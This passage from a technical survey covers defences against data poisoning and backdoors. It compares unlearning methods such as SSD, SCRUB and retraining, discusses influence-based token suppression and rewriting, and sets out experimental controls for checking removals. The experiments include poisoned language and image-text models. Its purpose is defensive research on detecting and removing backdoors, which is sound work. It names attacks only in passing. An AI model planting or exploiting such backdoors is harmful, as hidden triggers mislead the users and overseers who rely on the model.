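Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter most for the flagged examples. For each parameter, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that parameter, and takes the ratio of the sensitivity on the flagged examples to the sensitivity on the remaining data. If the ratio is above a threshold, SSD divides the parameter by a number proportional to the ratio. In Goel and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800. With a proportionality constant of 1, SSD would shrink a parameter with a ratio of 800 to 1/800 of its value.

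SCRUB alternates between two kinds of training. One pushes the model's outputs on the flagged examples away from the original model's outputs. The other trains the model on the labels of the remaining examples while keeping its outputs on those examples close to the original model's.

BadT, short for "bad teacher", trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the flagged examples and the original model on everything else. This makes the model's answers on the flagged examples random, whereas a defender wants the model to classify a horse with a red square as a horse.

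Continued training worked about as well as retraining. Both stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high. SSD and SCRUB also stopped the attacks but lost accuracy, and BadT did not reliably stop them.

Wrongly flagged examples account for much of the difference. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged about 2,800 images, of which about 2,300 were clean. Retraining without those 2,300 does little harm because more than 47,000 clean images remain. SCRUB, however, pushes the model away from its correct answers on all 2,300, and SSD may shrink parameters that the model needs for ordinary images.

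The problem was worse with less precise detectors. When Li and colleagues used SCRUB on the examples flagged by activation clustering, spectral signatures or plain influence functions, the attacks no longer worked, but the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

SSD has an advantage when the defender has found only a small part of the poison. In Goel and colleagues' backdoor experiment, it worked with 10% of the poisoned images identified. This is probably because a few parameters connect the trigger to the wrong class, and 50 examples are enough to locate them. SSD failed on the swapped labels, where no parameter had a ratio above 200 and the damage seemed more spread out.

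| Method | What it does with flagged examples | Result on Δ-Influence's flagged sets | Result with 10% of a simple backdoor's poison identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Leaves them out of a new training run | Stopped the attacks, kept accuracy | No improvement |
| Continued training | Leaves them out of further training | Stopped the attacks, kept accuracy | Poor |
| SSD | Shrinks the parameters they depend on most | Stopped the attacks, lost accuracy | Stopped the attack, lost accuracy |
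| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its original outputs on them | Stopped the attacks, lost accuracy | Poor |
| BadT | Makes the model's outputs on them random | Failed | Poor |

In the backdoor experiment, SSD lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average accuracy loss in the paper's own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

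SCRUB did much better on a medical dataset with only two classes, tissue with and without cancer. Pushing the model away from the wrong answer is enough there, because only one other answer is possible.

These results suggest that a defender with a long, unreliable list of suspects should retrain or continue training. SSD better suits a defender who has found a few poisoned examples, is sure about them, and can accept some loss of accuracy.

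### Unlearning when all the poison is known

Unlearning can fail even when all the poisoned examples have been found. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tested eight unlearning methods using the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The experiments covered an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on film reviews. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

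The results depended heavily on the attack. In one attack meant to lower the model's general accuracy, 750 poisoned images reduced it to 81.7%. Continued training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. SCRUB reached 85.5%, while gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned examples, reduced accuracy to chance. Against Witches' Brew, continued training generally failed, even though the model's ordinary accuracy stayed high.

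This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who used continued training successfully against the same kind of attack. The two experiments poisoned different amounts of CIFAR-10 (1.5% and 1%) and may have differed in how long and how aggressively they continued training. A defender should therefore test the repaired model on the known bad output rather than assume that continued training has worked.

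Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested two reasons for the failures and tested them on simpler linear models. First, poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of random clean examples, so a short repair may not move them back. Second, poisoned examples move the parameters in directions that clean examples barely affect.

A model with two parameters shows why the second reason matters. Let its output be *ax* + *bt*, where *x* describes the ordinary content of an image and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose poisoning has raised *b* from 0 to 5. Every clean image has *t* = 0, so the gradient for *b* is zero, and any amount of further training on clean images leaves *b* at 5. Retraining from scratch on clean images starts with *b* near zero and leaves it there. In a real network, training on clean images usually has some effect on the parameters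 that respond to the trigger, so the backdoor may fade slowly.

They also developed a test for leftover traces. Before training, the tester adds random noise *ξ<sub>z</sub>*, with standard deviation *ε*, to some of the images. After unlearning those images, the tester computes

$$I_z = \frac{g_z^\top \xi_z}{\varepsilon\,\|g_z\|},$$

where *g<sub>z</sub>* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. If the model has retained nothing about the noise, these values average zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 750 noisy images, random variation in the average is only about 0.04, so even an average of 0.1 would suggest that a trace remains.

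On CIFAR-10, this test detected traces that a standard test had missed. The standard test uses the loss to infer whether an example was in the training data, and by that measure most of the methods seemed to have worked.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also gave unlearning methods the full list of poisoned examples and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of mislabeled CIFAR-10 images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

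*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It treats clean training, learning the backdoor and unlearning it as three successive tasks, and derives a condition that unlearning must meet for the model to forget the backdoor completely. The resulting method, BI-BAU, removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect across a range of attacks while keeping accuracy high.

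### Suppressing or rewriting examples

The defender can use an influential example to teach the model the opposite behaviour instead of deleting it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did this in *IF-Guide* to make language models less toxic. They first tried deletion on a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing up to 10% of the documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

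They then scored individual tokens and selected 2% of them. The scores compare each token's influence on toxic text with its influence on harmless text, so that common words don't rank highly just because they affect everything. During training, the model minimises

$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j ,$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to token *j* and *T* is the set of selected tokens. The first term is ordinary training. The second lowers the probability of the selected tokens, with a strength set by *λ*, which was 1 in their experiments.

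Toxicity here is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 responses was toxic. For the 160-million-parameter model, it fell from 56.0% to 5.4%, compared with 30.4% after filtering out text flagged by a toxicity classifier. The side effect was larger for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Its toxicity fell from 59.3% to 8.5%, but its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Fine-tuning an already trained model with the same penalty raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

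The comparison with deletion does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the selection method changed too. Deleting the same 2% of tokens would have been a fairer test. The penalty could do more harm than deletion if the selection is wrong, because it would then train the model against correct text.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by keeping the selected examples the same. The study tested whether language models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses.

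Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were substantially larger than those from rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples.

Neither paper tested these methods on poisoned data, but rewriting seems promising for dirty-label backdoors. If the defender finds 250 of 500 triggered images and deletes them, the remaining 250 still teach the model the backdoor. If the defender corrects the labels instead, the remaining 250 still teach the backdoor, but the corrected images teach the model to ignore the trigger. Rewriting wouldn't work against a clean-label attack, where the labels are already correct, and it always requires the defender to know the correct label.

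Successful rewriting is also weak evidence that the original examples caused the bad behaviour, because new responses can change a model even if the old ones had hardly any effect. A defender who wants to know the cause still has to delete the examples and retrain.

### Checking why a removal worked

Attack success can fall after a removal for reasons unrelated to which examples were removed. The new model has less training data and may have learned the trigger less well by chance. In the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, removing a set that contained few of the poisoned examples still seems to have caused a large drop in attack success in one of three training runs.

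Removing the same number of examples at random shows how much of the change comes from having less data. If a training set has 750 poisoned examples, removing a random 10% of the set leaves about 675 of them, so the attack should normally still work. Removing exactly the poisoned examples shows what a perfect detector would achieve. Training several models with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

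In *TraceGuard*, Li and colleagues used all three controls on three attacks. They also tried removing the same number of examples chosen by ordinary measures of data quality, such as how well each caption matches its image. The table shows the mean attack success rate (%) and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 ± 12.5 | 67.2 ± 3.5 | 88.7 ± 3.2 |
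| Random, same number | 28.4 ± 22.4 | 57.5 ± 2.6 | 88.8 ± 1.8 |
| Lowest quality, same number | 26.8 ± 10.3 | 62.0 ± 3.4 | 87.9 ± 3.0 |
| TraceGuard's selection | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 4.2 ± 1.9 |
| All true poison | 1.3 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 5.6 ± 1.1 |

Removing the examples TraceGuard selected worked about as well as removing exactly the true poison, and far better than removing examples at random, so the choice of examples mattered. Attack success after random removal (first column) varied so much between seeds that a single run could have made random removal look like an effective defence.

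The same controls help explain losses in accuracy. On an attack called Shadowcast, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 72.0% after filtering. Removing only the true poison lowered it to 69.5%, while removing as many random clean examples as TraceGuard had removed in total left it at 93.0%. Apparently the poisoned examples had also helped the model learn the ordinary task, so the drop came from removing them rather than from discarding too many clean examples.

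For ToxicTextCLIP, the controls point to the poison that the filter missed. These figures come from one seed:

| Examples removed | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2 |
| TraceGuard's selection | 91.7 |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard found | 79.0 |
| All true poison | 1.6 |
| Random clean examples | 94.4 |

Removing the poison that TraceGuard found barely changed the result, while removing the rest of the poison as well almost eliminated the attack. Discarding clean examples may have made the attack stronger by leaving fewer examples to counteract it. However, without filtering, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time in the main experiment and 81.2% in this one, so a difference of about 12 points could be due to chance or the training setup.

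In a real attack, the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so can't remove all the true poison as a control. The defender can still remove random examples as a control and repeat the training, though each requires more models. If there is only enough computing time for a few runs, the defender could train two models without the suspects and two without an equal number of random examples, then test all four for the known bad output.
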